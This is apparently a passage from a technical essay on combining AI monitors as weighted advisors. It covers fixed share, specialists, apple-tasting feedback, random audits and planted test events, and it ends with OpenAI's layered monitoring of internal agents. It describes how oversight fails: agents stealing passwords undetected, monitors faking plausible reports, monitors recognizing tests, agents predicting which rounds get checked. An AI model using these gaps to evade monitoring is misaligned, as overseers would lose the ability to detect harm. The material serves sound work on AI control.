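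Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, use lotteries to achieve exact honesty from advisors that plan ahead. For every past round, the overseer draws one advisor at random and may give it a penalty point. The probability of a point is 1/2 plus a quarter of the advisor's loss in that round. The overseer then follows the advisor with the fewest points. In the running example, with the squared penalty, the detector's better forecasts reduce its expected points over 10,000 rounds by less than 0.001 compared with a constant forecast of one in 10,000. Chance typically moves each advisor's total by about 37 points, so the overseer would be choosing almost at random.

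The proof also assumes that each advisor regards different rounds as independent. A monitor that watches the same AI agent for a long time would violate this assumption, because what it learned about the agent in one round would affect its beliefs about others. An advisor that reports probabilities honestly in ordinary rounds may still behave differently in the rare cases that matter.

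## Which weighting rules keep listening to advisors who are rarely needed?

In the running example, exponential weights cut the detector's share of the weight to 0.09% by round 7,000 of a quiet stretch, just below the 0.1% threshold at which the overseer stops checking its warnings. Logarithmic penalties avoid much of this problem, but they need advisors that report sound probabilities, and many monitors only warn or stay silent. An overseer can instead keep the losses and change the weighting rule. The calculations below use the same learning rate (0.1), losses and threshold, except where noted.

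### A minimum weight

A *weight floor* is the smallest share of the total weight that an advisor can have. After each ordinary update, the overseer raises any smaller share to the floor and scales the other shares down to keep the total at 1. The idea comes from *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001), whose method moves the weights back into a chosen region at the end of each round.

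*Fixed share* is an older relative. In each round, every advisor gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the overseer divides the proceeds equally:

new share = (1 − α) × (share after the ordinary update) + α/K

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) presents a weighting rule designed for pools in which the best advisor changes over time. An advisor that did poorly for a while must be able to regain influence quickly, which it can't do if its weight has shrunk to almost nothing.

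Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove essentially the same regret bound for both rules in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, but the two rules behave quite differently in the running example.

A floor above 0.1% would keep the alarmist above the threshold too, so the overseer would check every round. A floor of 0.06% works only by luck. The alarmist's 0.06% can't trigger a check alone, but when the detector also warns, their combined share is at least 0.12% (0.15% at round 7,000), so the overseer still checks. With a second alarmist, the overseer would check every round, because the two alarmists would always hold 0.12% between them.

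Fixed share separates the two advisors much better. With α at 0.0001, each advisor receives about 0.0033% of the weight per round, and each false alarm removes about a tenth of its share. The alarmist raises a false alarm every round, so its share settles at 0.035%, where the loss equals the gain. The detector raises one only once in 100 rounds, so its share settles about 100 times higher. It holds about 3.5% after 7,000 quiet rounds and stays near that level however long the quiet lasts. Any α from about 0.000003 to 0.0003 keeps the detector above the threshold and the alarmist below it, so the overseer doesn't need to choose α precisely.

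The detector regains weight quickly under both rules. Suppose it has fallen to the 0.06% floor, which happens after about 74 false alarms, and then catches a costly event. The "nothing happens" advisor loses 1,000 and also falls to the floor. In the next round, the detector and the alarmist each have about half the weight. The detector reaches 90% after 22 more rounds, and the alarmist drops below the threshold after 69. Under fixed share, the detector starts from 3.5% and jumps to 99%.

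The speed depends on the learning rate. After the event, the detector's odds against the "nothing happens" advisor are roughly

floor × e^(learning rate × cost of a miss)

If the detector's weight has a floor of 0.06%, one event raises it from the floor to at least even odds when the learning rate is 0.0074 or more. At a rate of 0.0015, this would take five events, but it would also take nearly 5,000 false alarms for the weight to fall to the floor.

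The guarantee limits how much more the overseer can lose than the best *sequence* of advisors, rather than the best single advisor. With three advisors, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound on this excess loss is 326 for any sequence that switches advisors once, and 74 for one that never switches. If losses can reach 1,000, the 326 becomes 326,000, which is too large to rule out any outcome of interest.

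Logarithmic penalties give a more useful figure. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, calculate the exact worst case for fixed share on any stretch of rounds that starts after round 1:

ln(K − 1) − ln α − (length of the stretch − 1) × ln(1 − α)

Here α is the fraction of its weight that each advisor gives to the others. With three advisors and α at 0.0001, the overseer's penalty over any stretch of 10,000 rounds is at most 10.9 more than the best advisor's on that stretch. The ordinary limit is 1.1, but it covers only stretches that begin in round 1. Adamskiy and colleagues also prove that some version of fixed share does at least as well in the worst case as any other algorithm.

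Minimum weights protect rare warnings only if the overseer acts on a warning even when the advisors giving it hold a small share of the weight. An overseer that picks one advisor at random, in proportion to the weights, would act on only about one in 29 of the detector's warnings when the detector's weight is 3.5%. A larger α wouldn't solve this, because sharing only moves the weights towards equality.

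### Judging an advisor only when it gives advice

Adamskiy and colleagues show that fixed share gives exactly the same weights as a method that adds a new copy of every advisor to the pool in each round. That method weights each copy by its results since it joined. The copies are examples of *specialists*, also called sleeping experts, which give advice in some rounds and abstain in others.

In 1997, Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, gave a general way to adapt weighting rules to such advisors:

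1. Some advisors are "awake" in a round and the rest are "asleep".
2. The overseer uses only the awake advisors, in proportion to their weights.
3. It updates the awake advisors' weights in the usual way, then rescales them so that their combined weight is the same as before the round.
4. It leaves the sleeping advisors' weights unchanged.

This is the same as assigning each sleeper the overseer's own loss. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II*, a 2025 study of weather forecasts, applies the same idea differently, filling in each sleeper's forecast with the weighted average of the awake advisors' forecasts.

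With logarithmic penalties, the overseer's total penalty over the rounds when a specialist was awake is at most ln K more than the specialist's. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) extends similar guarantees to other losses. For a detector that is awake only when it warns, the limit of 1.1 applies to just the rounds an overseer cares about instead of the whole run. The detector's expected lead over a constant forecast of one in 10,000 exceeds the limit after about 35 warnings, or 3,500 rounds.

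Judging the detector only when it warns doesn't help it against the "nothing happens" advisor, which never warns. The two already had equal losses whenever both were silent, and the detector's false alarms still count in full because they all fall in rounds when it is awake. The detector does slightly worse than under the ordinary rule, because the "nothing happens" advisor gains the weight that the alarmist loses early on, while the sleeping detector gets none of it. After 7,000 quiet rounds, the detector has about 0.05% of the weight instead of 0.09%.

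Logarithmic penalties give a better result, as they did when advisors could not sleep. Suppose the detector reports 1 in 112 with each warning, the "nothing happens" advisor always reports one in a million, and the alarmist always reports 99%. After 7,000 quiet rounds, the detector has about 21% of the weight when it warns. The combined forecast is then about 1 in 530, well above the overseer's threshold of 1 in 1,001. If the detector had counted as awake throughout, its share would have been 33%.

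Specialists change the comparison much more if the overseer decides that the *"nothing happens"* advisor is asleep. That advisor never examines a case, so its silence is arguably not advice. But treating every silence as sleep would be a mistake, because the alarmist would then be the only advisor awake in most rounds. An advisor who is awake alone never loses weight, since step 3 restores whatever the update took away, so the overseer would check every round forever.

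A better rule is to count an advisor as awake whenever it has examined the case, whether or not it warns. The detector is then awake in every round and the "nothing happens" advisor in none. The alarmist is now compared with a detector that has looked and stayed silent, and its share falls below the threshold within about 69 rounds. After 7,000 quiet rounds, the detector has nearly all the voting weight, and no number of quiet rounds can transfer that weight to an advisor that doesn't look. But the overseer has to know which advisors examined the case. It could require each report to identify the evidence behind it, but an AI monitor can produce a plausible report without having examined anything.

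### Separate weights for separate situations

An overseer can also keep a separate set of weights for each kind of situation. Suppose the watched agent does something sensitive, such as handling passwords, in a tenth of all rounds, and every costly event occurs in those rounds. About 700 of 7,000 quiet rounds are then sensitive, and the detector raises about seven false alarms in them, so its share of the weight in sensitive rounds is still 33%. That share would fall to the threshold only after about 69,000 quiet rounds in total. The chance that this happens before the first costly event is about 0.1%, compared with one half under a single set of weights. The detector soon loses its influence in the other rounds, but this does no harm because no costly events occur there.

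An overseer can do this with specialists by entering each advisor once for every situation. Freund and colleagues give an example in which a program predicts the next digit of a string of zeros and ones from the previous three. There are eight situations and 256 ways to assign predictions to all eight. The program can compete with the best of the 256 by keeping 16 specialists, one for each pair of situation and prediction, and its guarantee is as good as if it had tracked all 256. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) reviews a similar reduction for learners that must do well on each of several groups of cases, which counts regret only in the rounds where a specialist is active.

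The drawback is that lessons from one situation don't carry over to another. With N equally common situations, the standard regret bound grows by a factor of √N, so ten situations raise it from 74 to about 234 for unit losses over 10,000 rounds. *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (2026) proves a lower bound from the same structure. Its construction puts the advisors in pairs, with only one pair awake in each round, so the learner has to solve a separate problem for each pair.

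Separate weights therefore help only if the overseer has a good idea of where costly events occur. If costly events were spread evenly over ten situations, each set of weights would have about an even chance of dropping the detector before the first event in its situation, and an event in one situation would not correct the weights for the other nine.

### A learning rate for each advisor's range

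The alarmist can lose at most 1 in a round, while the other two advisors can lose up to 1,000, so no single learning rate suits all three. Orabona gives a similar example, in which a cautious strategy gains or loses at most 0.1 and a risky one up to 100.

The *multi-scale* method of Bubeck and colleagues divides each advisor's result by that advisor's own range. For losses, the update is

new share = old share × e^((λ − η × loss) / range)

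The overseer sets λ in each round so that the shares add up to 1. When η is 1, a false alarm cuts the detector's weight by 0.1% and the alarmist's by 63% before this adjustment.

With the adjustment, the alarmist can lose weight only as fast as the others gain it, and advisors with a range of 1,000 gain slowly. The alarmist therefore takes about 410 rounds to fall below the overseer's threshold, compared with 62 under exponential weights with a rate of 0.1. An overseer that picks advisors at random loses only about 72 by following the alarmist, because the alarmist's share keeps shrinking.

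After 7,000 quiet rounds, the detector has 48% of the weight. If it then catches a costly event, its share rises to 72%. So this method works even for an overseer that chooses at random, and a single lucky or unlucky event doesn't decide the outcome. Its weakness is an early event that the detector misses. If both wide-range advisors fail in round 500, the alarmist's share jumps from almost zero to 60%, which leads to about 900 more needless checks.

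The method does little to improve the guarantee relative to the detector, whose losses have the largest range in the pool. *Impossible Tuning Made Possible* (2021) improves the guarantee's main term by making it depend on the best advisor's actual losses. A smaller term proportional to that advisor's range remains, and for the detector this term is at least as large as the loss from one miss.

Some algorithms combine these devices. *Unconstrained Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2023) uses multi-scale fixed share, which applies the multi-scale update and then redistributes a fraction of the weight according to the starting shares. One of Moulin and colleagues' truncating algorithms has separate learning rates and a weight floor. For three advisors and 10,000 rounds, its recommended floor is about 0.003%. That is enough for the proof, but the floor alone would have to be thirty times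 higher for the detector's advice to affect the decision.

### Acting on any warning

All the rules so far let the overseer ignore a warning if the weight behind it is small enough. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry on AI alignment, argues that the usual learning guarantees aren't good enough when a single mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe, and that a predictor should instead be reliable or indicate when it might not be.

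If one of the K advisors is perfect, the overseer can avoid misses entirely without knowing which one it is:

1. Check whenever at least one remaining advisor warns.
2. If nothing is wrong, drop every advisor that warned.

The perfect advisor never gives a false alarm, so the overseer never drops it. It warns of every costly event, so the overseer checks each one and misses none. After each false alarm, the overseer drops at least one of the other K − 1 advisors, so there are at most K − 1 false alarms.

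Majority voting with the same pool makes at most log₂ K errors, far fewer than the any-warning rule, but they can be misses as well as false alarms. With eight advisors, the any-warning rule makes at most seven false alarms, for a total loss of 7. The majority rule can make three errors, and if ties count as silence, all three can be misses, for a total loss of 3,000. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that majority voting is optimal up to a constant factor, but this is true only when all errors count the same.

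The seven false alarms occur only if the advisors err one at a time. If at least half of the remaining advisors join in each false alarm, three false alarms are enough to isolate the perfect advisor. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) uses this difference to decide when acting is worthwhile for an overseer that learns the truth only by acting on a warning. The any-warning rule already works under that restriction because it doesn't require knowing what happened in rounds when every advisor was silent.

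The assumption of one perfect advisor can also be weakened. Freund and colleagues describe earlier work by Avrim Blum that assumed that, in every round, at least one of a group of infallible specialists is awake. Similarly, the any-warning rule has no misses if every costly event triggers a warning from some advisor that never gives false alarms. For example, one monitor could cover data theft and another sabotage.

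With a very large pool, K − 1 false alarms may do more harm than one miss. Computer scientists have studied a closely related tradeoff, in which a program may answer "I don't know" instead of risking an error. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework that permits no errors. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) allows a fixed number of errors and minimizes the number of "don't know" answers.

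Instead of saying "I don't know", an overseer can check. Suppose it has a million advisors, one of them perfect, and is willing to accept one miss. It can begin by checking only when at least 1,000 advisors warn. Each false alarm then removes at least 1,000 advisors, so fewer than 1,000 false alarms can occur. If a miss occurs, the overseer keeps only the advisors that had warned, fewer than 1,000, and switches to the any-warning rule. The total cost is at most about 3,000, compared with about a million for the any-warning rule alone and up to 19,000 for majority voting. With fewer than about 1,000 advisors, accepting a miss in this way doesn't lower the total cost.

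### When no advisor is perfect

In the running example, the any-warning rule fails almost immediately. It drops the alarmist in round 1 and the detector after its first false alarm, typically around round 100. There is a 99% chance that it drops the detector before the first costly event. Only the "nothing happens" advisor is then left, so the overseer never checks again. By round 7,000, the overseer is practically certain to have reached this point. Exponential weights would have kept the detector far longer.

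Two results on nearly perfect advisors count every error as 1, so neither limits the number of misses. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) restates the known result that when the best of K advisors makes r errors, the lowest possible number of errors in yes-or-no prediction is of order ln K + r. *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* (2018) shows that randomizing can halve the leading term, from log₂ K to log₄ K.

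The obvious repair is to let each advisor give k false alarms and drop it at the next one. Suppose some advisor never misses an event and stays within that allowance. The overseer then has no misses. Every false alarm uses up part of at least one advisor's allowance, so there are at most

(K − 1)(k + 1) + k

of them. For three advisors with k at 100, that is 302. The detector isn't quite so good, since it misses a tenth of costly events, and no weighting rule can recover an event that only the alarmist warned of without also following the alarmist.

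A fixed allowance of k false warnings also runs out eventually, even for a good detector. An overseer could instead restore the allowance each time an advisor catches a real event. One in 112 of the detector's warnings is true, so the chance that b warnings in a row are all false is (111/112)^b. With an allowance of 500, that chance is about 1%. After 7,000 quiet rounds, the detector has used 70 of its 500, and the overseer still acts on every warning. An allowance of 100 would be too small, because the detector would have a 41% chance of running out before it first catches a real event.

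### What useless alarmists cost

A common objection to all these rules is that they protect bad advisors as well as rarely needed ones. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) treats robustness to incompetent experts and the guarantees of fixed share as separate goals, and it notes that no earlier method achieved both while also being fast. In the running example, the objection turns out to be weak against the alarmist:

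| Rule | Detector after 7,000 quiet rounds | Needless checks due to the alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 0.09% of the weight, ignored | 62 |
| Weight floor of 0.06% | 0.09%, heeded with the alarmist's help | 62 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.0001 | 3.5%, heeded | 67 |
| Specialists with logarithmic penalties | 21%, heeded | 2 |
| Separate weights, two situations | 33% in sensitive rounds, heeded there | 124 |
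| Multi-scale | 48%, heeded | 410 |
| Any warning, allowance of 500 | Heeded | 500 |

Even the largest figure is half the cost of one miss. The overseer can reduce it further because it can quickly learn from quiet rounds how often an advisor gives false alarms. Never acting costs 0.1 per round on average, so an advisor that warns in more than 10% of quiet rounds costs more than it could save. If an advisor warns in each of its first ten rounds and nothing is wrong, the overseer can safely drop it after those false alarms have cost 10. This depends on the overseer's estimates of how common and how harmful costly events are. If events were ten times as common as it believed, checking every round would be about as good as never checking.

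An advisor that warns at random in 1% of rounds is a harder case. During a quiet stretch, its record looks exactly like the detector's, so any rule that protects the detector also protects this advisor. Over 10,000 rounds, each random advisor adds about 100 to the overseer's losses, while the real detector reduces them by about 800 after subtracting its own false alarms. An overseer that acts on any warning can therefore do better than one that never acts with up to eight random advisors alongside the detector, but not with nine.

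That puts a limit on the whole pool, not on any single advisor. If 100 monitors each gave false alarms independently in 1% of rounds, at least one would warn in 63% of quiet rounds, and the overseer would lose about 6,300 over 10,000 rounds. It would lose less if the monitors' false alarms tended to fall in the same rounds. An overseer that wants to hear every rare warning should therefore cap the pool's combined false-alarm rate, at about 9% in the running example, and add a monitor only if tests show that it catches enough to justify its share of that total.

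## How can an overseer learn when it sees the truth only after checking?

The weighting rules described so far assume that the overseer learns after every round whether something was wrong. Some harm is obvious without checking, as when a hurricane sinks the ships. But if an AI agent copies a file of passwords and nobody checks, the round may look normal. Under *one-sided feedback*, the overseer learns the truth only in rounds where it checks.

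### Why an unchecked miss leaves no mark

Under exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1, the overseer in the running example stops checking the detector's warnings near round 6,900 of a quiet stretch. With full feedback, the overseer would miss the next costly event, and that loss would restore the detector's weight. With one-sided feedback, the overseer never checks again, so it never sees another loss, the weights stay fixed, and no later disaster counts against the "nothing happens" advisor. The chance of ending up in this state is about 54%, slightly higher than the chance of a quiet stretch that long, because an event that the detector misses also goes unrecorded.

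An overseer that acts on every warning from the detector avoids this trap, since each event the detector catches counts against the "nothing happens" advisor. But the overseer can't see the events the detector misses. Over a million rounds, the detector would catch about 90 of 100 costly events, and the overseer would know of only those 90. It would calculate a catch rate of 100% from its records, and would get the same figure for a detector that caught only 10 of the 100.

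### The apple-tasting problem

David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long studied this kind of feedback in the 1990s under the name *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a worker in a packaging plant who judges apples by their appearance. Tasting a good apple wastes it, and leaving a bad one untasted sends it to market. The worker can learn whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. For an overseer, tasting is checking, a wasted apple is a false alarm, and a bad apple sent to market is a miss.

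Helmbold and his colleagues showed how to adapt a learning rule that normally needs full feedback. If the rule makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses with full feedback, the adapted version makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

errors on average over T rounds. A short calculation shows where the second term comes from. Let the overseer check each silent round with probability γ. That costs about γT needless checks. Each mistake that the rule would have corrected after one miss now takes about 1/γ misses to come to light, which adds M₋/γ. The sum is smallest when γ is the square root of M₋/T, and it then equals the second term.

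The same calculation applies when a miss causes a loss of 1,000. With M₋ at 1, the best γ over 10,000 rounds is about 32%, and the total bound is about 6,300, far more than the 1,000 that the "nothing happens" advisor expects to lose. The bound falls below that advisor's expected loss only after 400,000 rounds, when the advisor is expected to have missed about 40 events. The bound is this large because it allows for an opponent that repeats the same undetected attack until a check finds it.

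In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) worked out how many errors are unavoidable. They first assume that some rule in the learner's pool is always right. With full feedback, the lowest possible number of errors then either stays constant or grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow with √T.

Any finite pool falls in the constant case, as the any-warning rule shows. The √T case needs an infinite pool, and the simplest example resembles a rare threat. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many kinds of action is dangerous, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can stay silent until its first miss identifies the dangerous kind, so it makes one error. With one-sided feedback, it could stay silent and miss the same action forever. If instead every kind is dangerous except one, the learner can warn every time until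 a check reveals the harmless kind, so it makes only one error even with one-sided feedback.

When no rule is always right, the best possible regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T). Here L is the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of errors that an opponent can force on the best non-random learner when one rule is perfect and feedback is full. For three advisors L is 1, so over 10,000 rounds the limits are about 35 and 910 if every error has a loss of 1. This result answered a question that Helmbold and his colleagues had left open. It is of little use in the running example, because the upper limit grows to 910,000 if any error can have a loss of 1,000.

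### Choosing what to check first

An overseer that reviews stored records can choose which to open first. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, give the learner this choice. They find that when one rule is perfect, the number of errors over n cases follows one of four patterns: it stays constant, grows no faster than ln n, grows roughly with √n, or grows in proportion to n.

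The freedom to choose which case comes next helps a great deal when the rules have an order the overseer can exploit. Suppose every case has a risk score, and all cases above some unknown cutoff are dangerous. The overseer can start with the highest score, work down and stop at the first harmless case, which is the only needless check. If an opponent picked the order, it could present scores ever closer to the cutoff and force errors in proportion to n.

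Choosing the order of inspection doesn't help much against a single unknown threat, for which the rate is still about √n. Imagine 10,000 records that contain 100 kinds of action, with 100 copies of each, and at most one kind is dangerous. The overseer can open one record of every kind, which may mean 100 needless checks. If it skips a kind, it risks 100 misses. No order of inspection changes those numbers. When no rule is perfect, Devale and colleagues show that regret grows at least roughly as fast as √n in the worst case, whatever the order.

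### Four classes of feedback

Apple tasting is a case of *partial monitoring*, which covers any problem in which the learner's feedback may not reveal its loss. Grant and Leslie report that every such problem with finitely many options and outcomes falls into one of four classes. The examples in the last column apply these classes to oversight.

| Class | Best possible regret grows with | Example |
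|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A constant | Checks are free, so the overseer always checks |
| Easy | √T | A check costs something, reveals the truth and stops any harm |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Only an audit reveals the truth, and it comes too late to stop harm |
| Hopeless | T | No check reveals whether something was wrong |

Apple tasting is "easy" in this sense because the overseer learns from an action that is sometimes the right one anyway. An audit after the fact always adds to the overseer's losses and is useful only for the information it gives. Alon and colleagues call such an option a "revealing action" and give a method that reaches the T^(2/3) rate for losses between 0 and 1. With three advisors and an audit as the fourth option, an overseer using their formula would audit about 5% of rounds if there are 10,000 and about 1% if there are a million.

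Small differences in what the overseer sees can move a problem from one class to another. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who picks one place to stand each day. Criminals leave when they see the officer, so the officer never learns whether a crime would have happened there, but receives a report of the crimes committed everywhere else. The officer's regret grows no faster than with full feedback, apart from a constant factor. With slightly less information, the problem can become hard. An overseer whose visible checks deter an AI agent is in a similar position, but it gets no report of what happened where it didn't check.

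### Counting a loss that the overseer rarely sees

An overseer that checks some rounds at random can still estimate every advisor's total loss. It uses *importance weighting*:

- If it checks a round, it divides each advisor's loss by the probability b with which it had decided to check.
- If it doesn't check, it records a loss of zero.

Suppose the detector misses an event that causes a loss of 1,000, in a round that the overseer had a 1% chance of checking. If the overseer checks, it records a loss of 1,000/0.01, or 100,000. Otherwise it records a loss of zero. The average is 1,000, the true loss, so the estimate is *unbiased* as long as every round has some chance of a check and the overseer knows that chance.

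Checking only some rounds gives the loss estimate a heavier tail. Alon and colleagues show that the estimate's average square is the squared loss divided by b, the probability of checking, so checking one round in 100 makes the average square 100 times larger than checking every round would. The table gives the detector's misses, which occur about once in 100,000 rounds.

| Chance of checking a silent round | Loss recorded for a miss that a check finds | Average number of rounds until a check finds one | Second moment |
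|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 100 million | 10,000 |

In every row the average recorded loss is 0.01 per round. Random checks make rare large losses rarer and larger in the record, which weakens the guarantees for heavy-tailed losses. If the overseer checked 1% of all rounds, the second-moment rate over 10,000 rounds would rise from about 1,050 to 10,500. If it instead checked every round in which the detector warns and 1% of the rest, nine in ten costly events would enter the record at their true size, and the rate would rise only to about 3,500.

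When the overseer finds a miss of this kind, the detector and the "nothing happens" advisor each receive a loss of 100,000 because both were silent. At a learning rate of 0.0015, the alarmist's weight then rises by a factor of e^150 relative to theirs. If this happened early in the run, the overseer would check almost every round until about round 100,000. Truncation prevents that by discarding the event. With or without truncation, reweighting makes poor use of the discovery, and the overseer would probably gain more by examining why the detector stayed silent.

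### What a clean sample proves

At a rate of one miss per 100,000 silent rounds, the overseer needs an average of 100,000 random checks of those rounds to find one of the detector's misses. It needs about 69,000 for an even chance of finding one and 300,000 for a 95% chance. At a cost of 1 per check, the average search costs 100 times as much as the miss it finds. So in the running example, random checks of silent rounds cost more than the harm they prevent, and they are worth doing only for what the overseer learns from them.

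An overseer will find nothing in most samples. By the *rule of three*, if n random checks turn up no events, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n clean checks is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a higher rate would have produced at least one finding more than 95% of the time.

| Clean checks of silent rounds | Rates ruled out | What this means in the running example |
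|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | Very little |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Checking every silent round isn't worth the cost |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The detector catches at least some costly events |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | The detector misses no more than it should |

An overseer can thus justify leaving silent rounds alone after fairly few checks, but needs ten times as many to show that the detector works. Even if the detector caught nothing, there would be a 37% chance that 10,000 checks would find no errors.

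The rule assumes that the checks are random, that the event rate is constant and that reviewers catch every event in the rounds they check. If they miss half of the events, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 6/n. If an agent can tell which rounds the overseer will check, a clean sample proves nothing about the unchecked rounds.

The overseer can decide round by round whether to check, instead of fixing the number of checks in advance. Grant and Leslie study *Thompson sampling*, in which a learner draws one possible state of the world at random from its current beliefs and acts as though it were true. In each silent round, the overseer would draw a rate of missed events from its beliefs and check the round only if that rate exceeded 1 in 1,001. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it checks nearly every silent round at first. After 1,000 clean checks it checks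 about 37% of silent rounds, and after 5,000 fewer than 1%. If no check finds a missed event, it makes about 2,400 checks in the first 10,000 rounds and about 2,200 more in the next 90,000.

Grant and Leslie apply the method to cases with d measured features, assuming that a standard statistical model (logistic regression) links the features to the danger. They prove that regret, averaged over the learner's starting beliefs, grows no faster than √(dT ln T). They cite credit card fraud as a natural use because a company learns at once whether a payment was fraudulent only if it investigates. The starting beliefs matter a great deal when events are rare, because an overseer that begins by thinking missed events very unlikely will check little and take a long time to find out if it was wrong.

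### Practicing on likely disasters

Random checking wastes most checks on harmless cases. Suppose half of the detector's misses fall in the 1% of silent rounds with the highest risk scores. Random checks confined to those rounds would find a miss about once in 2,000 checks instead of once in 100,000. Two models of learning with catastrophes build on this idea. Both are models of *bandit learning*, in which a learner sees only the result of the option it picks.

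One model separates practice from real use. During practice the learner can pick a dangerous advisor and observe the consequences safely, because the cases are simulations or because people review the advice without carrying it out. It then has to settle on one advisor for good. A catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is a tiny number, and ordinary rewards are at most B. To find an advisor within ε of the best, the usual method needs practice rounds in proportion to

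(B + 1/τ)² / ε²

When B is 1, the numerator is about a million if a catastrophe is set at 1,000, and about a trillion if a catastrophe is set at a million.

The model reduces this number by letting the learner practice on cases drawn from a guess about where catastrophes lie. It weights each result by how common the case is in real use compared with practice, and caps the resulting penalty at a(B + ε). The number a is the largest factor by which the guess understates how likely any case is to be among an advisor's catastrophes. The numerator becomes

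(B + a(B + ε))²

For an a of 10 and an ε of 0.1, this is 144, however costly a catastrophe is.

The cap can't hide a bad advisor. Under the model's assumptions, at least one advisor never risks a catastrophe, so the best score is at least zero. Any advisor within ε of the best score must have an average penalty below B + ε. The cap is high enough that any average penalty it lowered would still be at least B + ε, so an advisor that scores well under the cap would score just as well without it.

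The other model drops the separate practice phase. An opponent chooses the cases, and in each round the learner picks an option and decides at random whether to make the round an exploration step. In an exploration step it sees the reward and the risk of catastrophe but receives neither. Otherwise it takes the consequences without observing them. The rule for exploring is:

1. Estimate the expected cost of a catastrophe in this round, and divide it by a tolerance z.
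2. Explore with that probability, or with a small base probability if that is higher. If the estimated cost exceeds z, always explore.
3. Cap the observed penalty at z, divide the result by the probability of exploring, and use it to update exponential weights.

In the running example with z at 10, the probability of exploring is about 89% after the detector gives a warning and 0.1% when it gives none. The cap is again harmless, because a round with an expected cost above z is always an exploration step and so never causes damage.

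With suitable settings, both regret and the number of exploration steps are of order T^(5/6) with high probability, and neither depends on the size of a catastrophe. Every bound for a learner that must accept whatever losses occur does depend on that size. But T^(5/6) grows almost as fast as T. Ignoring constants, the overseer explores in about 2,150 of 10,000 rounds and 100,000 of a million, and needs 64 times as many rounds to halve the share used for exploration. The proof is loose, and a rate near T^(2/3), as in the hard class, may be possible.

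The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. In every round, the learner needs an estimate of the danger that is never too low, and the total of these estimates can't exceed the true total by more than a constant factor. An overseer with such estimates has already solved much of its problem. If an agent finds a kind of attack that the detector can't recognize, the 0.1% estimate for when the detector is silent is far too low, and the guarantee no longer holds. There must also be an option that is always safe. An overseer can often stop an AI agent without much harm, but not a self-driving car in traffic. Finally, exploration must be harmless, so the overseer has to check an action before it takes effect rather than audit it a week later.

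### Tests with known answers

An overseer that plants its own events knows the truth without checking. Telling a 90% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 80 planted events, compared with about 800,000 ordinary rounds. If a detector catches 30 planted events in a row, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of events of that kind.

The overseer can also use planted events to update the weights, provided that it corrects for how common they are. If it plants one in every 100 rounds, planted events are 100 times as common as real ones, so a planted miss should count as 10 instead of 1,000. The "nothing happens" advisor still loses 0.1 per round on average, but the second moment of its loss falls from 100 to 1, and the second-moment rate over 10,000 rounds from about 1,050 to 105. Random checks have the opposite effect. With exponential weights at a learning rate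 of 0.1, the "nothing happens" advisor would lose about 100 in the first 1,000 rounds and the detector about 20. The detector would then hold nearly all the weight, even if no real event had occurred.

The correction requires an estimate of how often real events occur, which planted events can't provide. If real events occurred only once in 100,000 rounds, missing a planted event should count as 1, and the detector would be slightly worse than no detector.

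Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than two decades. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the threat and, if so, reveals that it was a test. The airport can then measure each screener's catch rate without waiting for real threats.

The tests also give screeners something to find, which matters because people are worse at finding things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved performance in the long stretches between bursts. Human reviewers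 who back up an AI monitor may need the same kind of practice. A trial in which half of the cases are attacks will probably overstate the share these reviewers catch in ordinary work, where attacks are rare.

Someone has to think of each planted event, so a detector can do well on every planted attack and fail on one that nobody imagined. An AI monitor may also recognize that it is being tested, or a developer may tune it to the kinds of attack in the tests.

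### Layers, audits and recorded incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI combines several of these methods to watch AI agents that work inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes a monitoring system with four automated layers:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity
- **Layer 1:** a reviewer that is itself an AI model
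- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent
- **Layer 3:** automated investigation

People then respond to what the layers find, with the aim of intervening before an incident grows.

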